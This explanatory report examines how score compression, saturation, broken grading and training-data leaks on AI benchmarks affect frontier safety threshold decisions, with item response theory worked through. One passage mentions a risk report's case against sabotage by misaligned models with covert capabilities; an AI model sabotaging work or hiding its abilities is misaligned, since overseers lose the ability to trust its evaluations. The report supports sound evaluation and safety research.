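# Score compression in capability evaluations and its effect on safety threshold decisions

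## How frontier safety policies turn test scores into decisions

A frontier safety policy sets out how an AI company will test its most capable models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks, and what safeguards it will add once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Much of the evidence for these decisions comes from test scores. Score compression can make large differences in ability show up as small differences in score. A company that relies on compressed scores may not notice that a model has reached the level its policy describes.

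METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Sixteen companies agreed to write their own at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025. Nine of these policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or further analysis. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that defines and assesses such thresholds, and New York's RAISE Act will require them to publish safety frameworks from January 2027. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice under the AI Act must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one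 that their model has not reached.

### The current thresholds

The policies most often cover three dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up every other danger. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now at version 2, has two tiers. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" when it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework may soon change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was preparing a new version.

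| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five); or the company observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation | High: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
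| Biology and chemistry | Known weapons: significant help to people with a basic technical background in making and using weapons with catastrophic potential. Novel weapons: a substitute for the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | High: meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Critical: an expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could complete the whole engineering cycle without a human |
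| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or plans and executes novel attacks on such targets from a high-level goal |

The gap shown by the empty cell in the table predates the latest version. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the tests companies ran on their 2025 models and also found that Anthropic assessed cyber ability without a formal threshold.

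Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. In version 3.0 of its framework, as quoted by METR, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". The company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro against two levels for cyberattacks and two for machine-learning research. Each pair had one level for "uplift", the help a model gives people, and one for "autonomy", what the model can do by itself.

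The companies also differ in how firmly they bind themselves, so crossing the same kind of threshold can have quite different consequences at each. OpenAI's framework makes safeguards a condition of deployment, but allows adjustments if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. Anthropic moved some of its former commitments into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company promises to work towards these recommendations but does not commit to them unilaterally. It keeps some unconditional promises, such as maintaining its existing protections against weapons misuse.

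### From a threat to a determination

OpenAI's framework describes the steps between a danger and a decision in unusual detail. In its biology category, the process starts with a threat scenario in which a person with basic scientific training uses a model to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI turns this scenario into a capability threshold, the High level in the table. Nobody can test that ability directly, because that would mean letting novices build weapons, so the company uses proxy tests, which give indirect evidence. Its biology tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent, and include questions on how to fix failed laboratory procedures. For GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, the Future of Life Institute lists virology problems that combine text with images, questions on laboratory protocols, and an outside assessment by the biosecurity group SecureBio.

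OpenAI sets a cut score for each automated test in advance (it calls this an "indicative threshold"). Reaching that score suggests that a model may have crossed the capability threshold. Staff then compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can either make the determination, which is the formal judgement on whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve studies in a real laboratory or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour.

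The safeguards a model needs depend on which capability level OpenAI judges it to have reached. A model at the High level for biology needs protection against theft and misuse before OpenAI releases it. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A score above the cutoff does not by itself decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI describes that decision as a holistic judgement based on all the available evidence, including how sound the tests are. Google DeepMind separates the test result from the decision more visibly by setting an "alert threshold" below each Critical Capability Level as an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyber uplift, but the company concluded that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level.

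Anthropic gives scores a less formal role. Its first policy, in 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, reasoning that fixed tests may miss new risks or trigger alarms too early. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about sabotage by misaligned models on eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In this kind of case, a test score is one piece of evidence, and no single number triggers action. By contrast, METR found that xAI and the coding company Magic put heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks.

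All of these arrangements share a weakness, which is that someone must compare a numerical test score with a threshold written in words. In cybersecurity, for example, one common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the test taker breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, scored 76% in November. The High threshold, however, asks whether a model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A score of 76% doesn't settle that question, because a real target may have staff watching the network and has no flaw planted for the attacker to find. Someone at the company has to judge which percentage would be worrying, with little help from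 the threshold's wording. At the time, OpenAI chose to plan as though each new model might reach High.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Ruling out a threshold means showing that a model lacks the capability in question, and ruling it in means showing that the model has it. When the evidence is too weak to do either, the policy needs a default.

For most of the short history of frontier safety policies, companies have relied on ruling out dangerous capabilities. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, the company had to add stronger safeguards. OpenAI's process has a similar shortcut. If a model scores below the cut scores on the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks High or Critical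 capability and recommend no further action.

Easy proxy tests can show cheaply that a model has not reached a threshold. A model that cannot solve basic hacking exercises will almost certainly fail at a whole attack on a defended company, provided that the testers have drawn out its best performance. The reverse inference is much weaker, because a model can pass every exercise and still lack something that a real attack requires. Showing that a model has reached a threshold therefore calls for expert trials or laboratory studies, which take far more time and money. Companies also have a commercial interest in ruling out a threshold, because doing so spares them the cost of new safeguards.

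The method worked well while models were weak. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that, until then, its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote of its threshold for AI research that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

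OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, and its *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) placed the model at that level. In November, Anthropic determined that it had met its AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that this judgement rested on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that the company's July models were past their early-warning threshold.

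### How compression enters the decision

Score compression takes two forms. In one, scores crowd together near the maximum. In the capture-the-flag results, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 49 percentage points higher than GPT-5, which left the next model at most 24 points to gain, however much more capable it was. A test is saturated when the strongest models score so close to the highest attainable score that the test no longer separates them, usually because its tasks have become too easy for them.

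Scores can also cluster well below the maximum. Suppose a test has 30 questions, of which 20 are easy for every current model and 10 are too hard for all of them. Every model scores 20, even if one is much more capable than the others, because the test has no questions of intermediate difficulty to separate them. Similar scores do not prove compression, however, since the models may be similarly capable. An observer cannot determine which explanation is right from the scores alone.

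The two forms tend to cause different problems. If scores crowd near the maximum, new models usually land above any cut score that the company has set, so the company can no longer use that test to rule out that a model has reached the threshold. It cannot use the test to confirm this either, since the test is only a proxy. If scores crowd below the cut, the company may be falsely reassured. A new model scores much like a predecessor that the company has already cleared, and the shortcut in OpenAI's process would allow the assessment to end there.

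Compression can also distort decisions that involve no cut score, because the policies often depend on comparisons between models. Anthropic must publish a new risk analysis between its regular reports when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. OpenAI's framework covers minor updates only if they bring unexpectedly large increases in capability. If scores understate such increases, a full assessment may never begin. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is even more vulnerable to compression. One way to meet it is for one year to bring as much progress as two years would have at the earlier rate. Establishing this requires a scale that measures the distance between successive models, because on a saturated test progress could appear to slow even when its pace had doubled.

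A threshold policy can still be useful, since a determination can draw on other evidence and a cautious company can act before it is certain. But these policies were developed when models readily scored low on the tests and a low score was informative. It is unclear whether a company following such a policy can still notice when a model crosses a threshold if its tests give nearly the same score to models below and above it.

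## Ceiling effects: what a score loses near its maximum

A test has a ceiling effect when its tasks are so easy for those who take it that their scores cluster near the maximum. The term comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and attitudes with tests. Health researchers often check for ceiling effects because they use questionnaires to track whether patients are getting better. Many use a rule from quality criteria that Terwee and colleagues published in 2007. Under this rule, a ceiling effect is present if more than 15% of respondents get the highest possible score. *Patient-reported outcome measures for hip preservation surgery* applies the rule to questionnaires for hip patients.

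A respondent who starts with the maximum score cannot score higher next time. *The Childbirth Experience Questionnaire (CEQ)*, a Danish study of new mothers, describes this as a particular problem for follow-up surveys. The measured average improvement is too small, especially among people who began with high scores. Measured differences between people also shrink, because everyone at the maximum gets the same score.

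The 15% figure is a convention, and other studies use different rules. *Assessment of the Psychometric Properties of the Tampa Scale of Kinesiophobia (TSK)*, a Polish study of a questionnaire about fear of movement, looked for more than 20% of respondents in roughly the top 5% of the range. The two rules can give different results for AI benchmarks. On Math-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% in data that Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) collected for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. No model had a perfect score, so there is no ceiling effect under the 15% rule, but there is one under the Polish rule because all five scores are in the top 5% of the range. The 15% rule also suits large groups of respondents better than a handful of models, since one perfect score among five models is already 20%.

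### A test with 100 equally hard tasks

A simple example shows how much a score loses near its maximum. Suppose a test has 100 equally hard items (single questions or tasks). Let x be a model's ability minus the items' difficulty, and let the model's chance of solving any one item be 1/(1+e^-x). The sampling error in the table is how much the model's score would typically vary by luck across many such tests.

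| x | Expected score | Gain over the previous row | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |

Each row represents the same increase in ability. The first increase adds 23 points to the score and the fourth adds 3, so steady progress would look like a slowdown to about an eighth of the earlier pace.

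The sampling error also shrinks towards the top, but more slowly than the gains do. When a tester compares a model at x = 3 with one at x = 4, the errors in the two scores combine to 2.5 points, almost as much as the expected gap of 2.9. The stronger model will score no higher than the weaker one in about one comparison in six. Between x = 0 and x = 1, this would happen less than once in a thousand comparisons. Using 10,000 such items would cut the errors to a tenth, but a few dozen faulty items could then matter as much as sampling error.

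A perfect score is even less useful for estimating how capable a model is. Suppose a model solves 50 items out of 50. A model with a 94% chance on each item would manage this only about once in 20 attempts, so the tester can be fairly confident that x is at least 2.8. The result sets no similar upper limit on ability, because higher values of x always fit it better: the chance of a perfect score is 40% at x = 4, 88% at x = 6 and close to 100% at x = 10. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark. That score set a minimum for the model's skill at such tasks, but not the maximum that a company needs to rule out a threshold.

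FrontierMath Tier 4 went from very hard to nearly exhausted in fourteen months. The research group Epoch AI built it from mathematics problems, the hardest of which can take a specialist several days. The best model solved about 5% at the launch in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that AI had by then solved every problem at least once and that Epoch declared the test saturated. Tier 4 now has 41 scored problems, so Astra solved 40 of them, and its successors can gain at most one problem, however much better they are at mathematics.

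Models that score near the maximum on a test may still have a great deal of room to improve. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 unsolved problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two (3%), and the other models solved none. Scores bunch on this test too, but at the bottom, where four models of possibly quite different ability share a score of zero.

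### Why scores bunch, and how to check

Easy items are one reason strong models get similar scores. The test may also have items that are all equally difficult, wrong answers in its key, or questions that leaked into the models' training data. The models may also be similar in ability. A company needs to tell these causes apart, because mistaking one for another can lead it to the wrong conclusion about a threshold.

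To check whether a test's items are too easy, evaluators can give the same models a harder test and see whether their scores spread out. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, did this in October with ten problems and thirty expert reviewers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and a system that academics had built around it solved nine. A system built on Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, made major errors in everything it submitted. In May, Epoch AI had estimated from general benchmarks that such models were only about four months behind. A gap of seven to zero is far too large to be explained by luck, even on a test of only ten problems. But the test covered only mathematics, so it doesn't show that the general estimate was wrong.

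A test whose items are all equally difficult is useful for only a short time as models improve. In the example above, scores climb from 5% to 95% as x goes from -3 to 3, and outside that range the test separates models poorly. If the same 100 items were spread evenly over those six units of difficulty, with x measured from the middle of the range, the step from x = 3 to x = 4 would add 6 points instead of 3. The test would be less precise in the middle, where the step from 0 to 1 would add 15 points instead of 23. Testers can check for uniform difficulty by looking at how often models of different strength solve each item. If all items go from mostly failed to mostly solved at about the same model strength, their difficulties are close together.

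Broken grading is harder to spot because it lowers the highest achievable score below 100% by an unknown amount. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of programming ability, is the best-documented case. Each of its 500 tasks asks a model to fix a real problem in open-source software, and hidden automated tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI had selected the tasks in 2024 with the help of software engineers to remove flawed ones. By February 2026, the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test, and published its answer in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

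OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required implementation details that the task description did not specify, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

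These percentages come to 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the whole test. If no legitimate solution could pass any of them, the real maximum was about 84%, and the record was only three points below it. Anyone who took 100% as the maximum would have thought that a fifth of the test was still left to solve. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5 to 10% of the tasks were invalid.

Expert review of the items that strong models fail can check for broken grading, but it will miss cases where the grader accepts bad work. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed solutions that the automated grader had passed, and would have rejected many of them. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

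FrontierMath had the same problem on a larger scale. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and conservatively assumed an error rate of 10%. The update described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If a flawless solver had lost the mark on each of these 19 problems, it would have scored about 62% on the old version. The rise from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% to Astra's 97.6% therefore reflects both progress in the models and repairs to the test, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

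Leaked questions raise scores. The flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified help to expose this, because a model trained on the original fix can supply details that the task description omits. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning cited the release notes in which the required parameter first appeared. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Later scores also suggest leakage. Paul, in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, cites a score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which requires passing about 50 of the 82 flawed tasks. Lucky guesses at a function name, or reviewers judging tasks too harshly, may explain some of these passes, but probably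 not all.

The usual check for leaks compares items a model may have seen with similar items it has not. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* asked models to name the faulty file from a problem's description, without access to the code. They were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, and at most 53% of the time on software projects outside SWE-bench. FrontierMath allows a similar comparison, since OpenAI paid for it and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems then in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had kept back. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, though the difference was not statistically significant. This check stops working near the ceiling, because a model that solves 40 of 41 problems must do almost equally well on both groups.

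The direction of the error matters for a safety decision. A leak makes a model look more capable than it is and may lead a company to add safeguards it doesn't need, while broken grading can make a dangerous model appear to have stalled below a cut score. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to track the kind of ability that SWE-bench Verified measures, and it stopped reporting scores on that benchmark after the audit. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

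Models with equal scores near the maximum may really be equally capable. The most direct check is to test them on new, harder items, with enough items that a tie would be good evidence of similar ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether a model's correct solutions to easy items can be used to predict how well it would do on harder ones. It took tasks that the three best models of one half-year had all solved, and looked only at correct solutions to those tasks by models of the next half-year, so the scores were identical. An AI judge compared the records of how the models had reached their answers, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict each model's ability on harder tasks. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from giving every model the same average estimate. The models therefore differed predictably in ability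 even though their scores were equal. However, the method failed when judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which were trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to count saturated tests. They started from 61 reports by major developers and from widely cited papers, and kept 60 text-based benchmarks with usable public leaderboards. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio, R. Their saturation index, exp(-R²), is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error and close to 0 when the models clearly differ.

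By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), including 14 with very high saturation (at least 0.9). Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private did not seem to reduce saturation, though only four of the benchmarks had private questions.

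The index registers bunching at any level, because it uses the best observed score in place of the maximum. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 with its leading models at around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues define bunching below the ceiling as "stagnation" and bunching near it as "saturation", but their figure of 29 includes both. The study therefore shows that score compression is common, but gives less evidence of how often easy items cause it.

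The index also depends on how the formula estimates noise. The researchers used the square root of the number of items, not the number itself, to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. Math-500 therefore counts as having about 22 items, and the standard error of its one-point gap is 3.4 points. With all 500 items, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index would fall from 0.92 to 0.14, which is "low" in the study's own categories, although the gap would still miss the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers counted every item in full, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the ranking depends much less on this choice than the total does. The study's finding that larger tests saturate less has a related weakness, since the formula gives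 a larger test a lower index for the same gap.

### Whether saturation counts against a test

Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* (ICML 2026) that a score supports a claim about an ability only if someone has validated the test for the kind of system that takes it, and that the usual response to saturation, building a harder test, overlooks this. The same score can mean different things for two systems if developers trained one of them with the test in mind. On this view, saturation is also evidence about whether the test still measures what it once did. Schmon illustrates the argument with three older benchmarks and proposes that a benchmark's makers publish a short report stating the assumptions behind its scores.

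The SWE-bench audit makes the first half of the argument hard to dispute. A correct fix is good evidence of programming skill if the model has never seen the project, but poor evidence if it has memorised the original fix. The second half is weaker, because a sound test will also saturate once models have mastered the skill. Saturation counts against a test only if tests that have lost their validity saturate more readily than sound ones.

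If optimisation for particular tests were the main cause of saturation, models should do better on the benchmarks that developers aim for than on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested this by estimating each model's ability twice, once from each group. The estimates from the targeted benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher, not much more than random splits of the data would give. This is evidence against general score inflation, although an average over many benchmarks could still hide a few badly compromised ones.

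Paul offers contrary evidence. Scores fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, and from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, to 0.37% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. Paul concludes that a benchmark can rank models reliably without supporting broader claims about what they can do. Schmon's argument implies such drops, but a harder successor would also produce them, and SWE-bench Pro's developers meant it to be harder. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have also since risen, with OpenAI reporting 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

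SWE-bench Verified and Tier 4 are both saturated, and they are the two cases with the best evidence. SWE-bench Verified had both leaks and broken grading. On Tier 4, comparing private and shared problems showed no sign of a leak, at least for GPT-5.4 Pro, and Astra later solved seven of First Proof's ten research problems. Only an audit or a comparison with fresh problems revealed what the high scores meant. Saturation is therefore a good reason to investigate a test's validity but weak evidence of what the investigation will find.

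*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, argues that a saturated test can still serve as a coarse filter. For instance, it can show that a new model falls well short of the leading models, but it is less reliable for ranking strong models.

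## Item difficulty and where a test measures precisely

The example of 100 equally hard tasks used the simplest form of item response theory, a family of statistical models that put test takers' ability and items' difficulty on the same scale. Psychologists and exam designers developed these models for testing people. AI researchers now fit them to tables of which language model solved which item, to estimate how hard each item is and how precisely the test measures language models of a given ability.

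### From the Rasch model to a guessing floor

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. It gives the probability P that a test taker solves an item:

P = 1 / (1 + e^-(θ - b))

Here θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and e is about 2.718. When θ equals b, P is one half, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test taker solves it half the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e. The scale has no natural zero, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the probabilities unchanged. Difficulties from two separate studies are therefore comparable only if something links them, such as shared items or models.

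The Rasch model assumes that all items separate strong from weak test takers equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each item a discrimination, a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^-a(θ - b))

With a = 1 this is the Rasch model. The chance of success then rises from 27% for a test taker one unit below the item's difficulty to 73% for one a unit above it. With a = 2 it rises from 12% to 88%. If a is close to zero, all test takers have nearly the same chance, and the item's difficulty means little. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that estimating b then means dividing by a number near zero, so one such item can dominate an average.

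The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor, c, for test takers who pick an answer blindly:

P = c + (1 - c) / (1 + e^-a(θ - b))

On a four-option question, c might be 0.25. A test taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty would then answer correctly 62.5% of the time.

For language models, discrimination seems to matter much more than guessing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted item response models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, most of which test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch assumption on all eight. Adding a guessing floor helped on one at most. Refusing a request doesn't involve guessing among options, so this is weak evidence about multiple-choice exams. But *Does Item Response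 Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found much the same on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On the English business questions, adding discrimination reduced a measure of misfit from 0.108 to 0.066, and adding a guessing floor as well reduced it only to 0.062. One possible reason is that language models that can't answer a question often pick the same plausible wrong option instead of choosing at random.

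### Test information

A tester estimates a model's ability by finding the θ that makes its observed answers most probable. The estimate is precise if this probability falls off sharply on both sides of its peak, and calculus gives the sharpness. Let u be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without guessing, the logarithm of the answer's probability has slope a(u - P) as θ changes. Differentiating again gives -a²P(1 - P), whether the answer was right or wrong. Dropping the minus sign and adding up all the items gives the test information, I:

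I(θ) = Σ a²P(1 - P)

The standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√I(θ), where I(θ) is the test information at ability θ. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025) notes that an item with discrimination a contributes the most information, a²/4, when its difficulty equals the model's ability. Items that are far too easy or too hard contribute little because the tester could predict the result almost with certainty.

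The table applies the formula to two tests of 100 Rasch items. In the first, every item has difficulty 0. The second has 80 items of difficulty 0 and 20 of difficulty 4.

| Ability | Information, all items at 0 | Standard error, all items at 0 | Standard error, 80 items at 0 and 20 at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.23 | 0.47 |

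At ability 0, each item in the first test contributes 0.25, for a total of 25 and a standard error of 0.20. At ability 4, where a model solves nearly every item, each contributes only 0.018. As in the earlier example, luck changes the score by only about 1.33 points there. But the score rises by only 1.77 points per unit of ability, so the standard error is 1.33 divided by 1.77, or 0.75. Even that understates the uncertainty, because a model at ability 4 has a 16% chance of a perfect score, which sets no upper limit on ability.

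Replacing 20 items nearly halves the error at ability 4 and barely increases it at ability 0. The tester would need about 363 items of difficulty 0 to get the same precision at ability 4. A test for a capability threshold therefore needs items with difficulty close to the ability the threshold describes, and making the test longer is a poor substitute. The risk of misjudging a model at a given precision depends on where the company sets the cut score.

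High discrimination doesn't solve the problem either. An item with a = 2 gives four times as much information as one with a = 1 about a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty. It gives a third less about a model two units above that difficulty, and less than a tenth as much about a model four units above it. If all of a test's items are equally difficult, higher discrimination therefore makes the test stop being useful sooner as models improve.

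A test can have a low average score and still measure the strongest models imprecisely. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that its makers filtered to be hard for the models of the time. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) gave its 513 text-only multiple-choice questions to a range of models and kept the 29 models with nearly complete answers. Average accuracy was only 17% on the questions that at least one model solved. Yet precision peaked at an ability of -0.35, in the range of most of the models, and dropped sharply above 0, where only the two or three strongest were. The peak moved when the researchers restarted the fit from different values, as expected with only 29 models. They also had to leave out 85 questions that no model solved, and any sound questions among these would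 add precision for the strongest models.

A test can also be imprecise in the middle of its range if neighbouring items are far apart in difficulty. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in 25 benchmarks, rescaling each one's difficulties to run from 0 to 1. Eight had a gap of at least 0.1. Three of the eight were editions of AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, but HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, also had a gap, of 0.165. The researchers also proved that if a model improves only within a stretch of difficulty no wider than the largest gap, no statistical test can reliably detect the improvement, however often the tester repeats the items.

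That theorem describes the worst case. In the Rasch model, which the researchers used to estimate the difficulties, a more able model has a better chance on every item, so part of the gain would show up in its results on the items on either side of a gap. The gap makes the measurement less precise but doesn't hide the improvement altogether. Because of the rescaling, the gap measure also cannot show whether a benchmark's hardest items are hard enough for a new model, which matters more for a threshold decision.

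### Calibrating difficulty

Evaluators can estimate an item's difficulty from people's answers, from expert ratings or from the results of AI models.

Exam designers usually rely on human test takers to estimate item difficulty. *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) uses Rasch difficulties from students' answers, with a median of 2,155 responses per item and an average standard error of 0.061. The information formula also applies to items, so the error in an item's difficulty shrinks as the sum of P(1 - P) over everyone who tried it grows. With 2,155 test takers the error can be as low as 0.04, but with 29 models that each answer once it cannot fall below 0.37. Few evaluators could find 2,000 people to try an item that takes a specialist days. Some instead record how long skilled people need for a task and use that time as its difficulty.

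Experts can rate an item's difficulty without data on attempts, so they can rate items that nobody has solved yet. But a rating is an opinion about what people find hard, and the distances between ratings may not mean much. Some evidence suggests that human judgement and fitted difficulty agree. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier project, Easy2Hard-Bench, in which difficulties from item response theory matched people's pairwise comparisons better than GPT-4's ratings did.

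AI benchmarks mostly estimate item difficulty from the models' own results. For non-agentic benchmarks, Sun and colleagues ran 12 models of very different sizes on each item up to 32 times. They argue against measuring difficulty by the plain failure rate, because it depends on which models took the item. That dependence matters when different models have taken different items. If every model has taken every item equally often, the Rasch model ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates and adds only the distances between them.

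Once the models' abilities are known, a tester can add a new item to the scale by holding those abilities fixed and finding the difficulty that best fits the item's results. Sun and colleagues used this method to fill gaps in the scale. An AI model rewrote existing questions, the 12 models attempted the new versions, and human experts checked the final choices. Adding three items per benchmark shrank the three largest gaps by 21 to 39% in total. A company could use this method to fill a gap just below a cut score, provided it already has models on both sides of the gap.

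The small number of models is a persistent problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items using one half, and re-estimated those items' discrimination using the other. On the safety benchmark AdvBench, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. When they added statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, the items kept 68%. A test's information depends on the square of discrimination, so inflated estimates from few models can make the test look far more precise than it is.

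### Items that no model has solved

When every model fails an item, the results set a minimum for its difficulty but no maximum, just as a perfect score does for a model's ability. If ten models of ability 2 all fail an item, its difficulty is probably above 3, because all ten would fail an item of difficulty 3 only 4% of the time. The higher the assumed difficulty, the better it fits the results, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite.

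*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) removes such items before fitting, as Sharma and colleagues did. Hofmann and colleagues keep them, but warn that their fitted model effectively gives them all the same maximum difficulty, so it cannot tell a slightly harder item from a much harder one until a more capable model has taken the test. Their method is designed for adaptive testing, which chooses each item to suit the model taking it, so a model stronger than all the earlier ones would soon be given these items.

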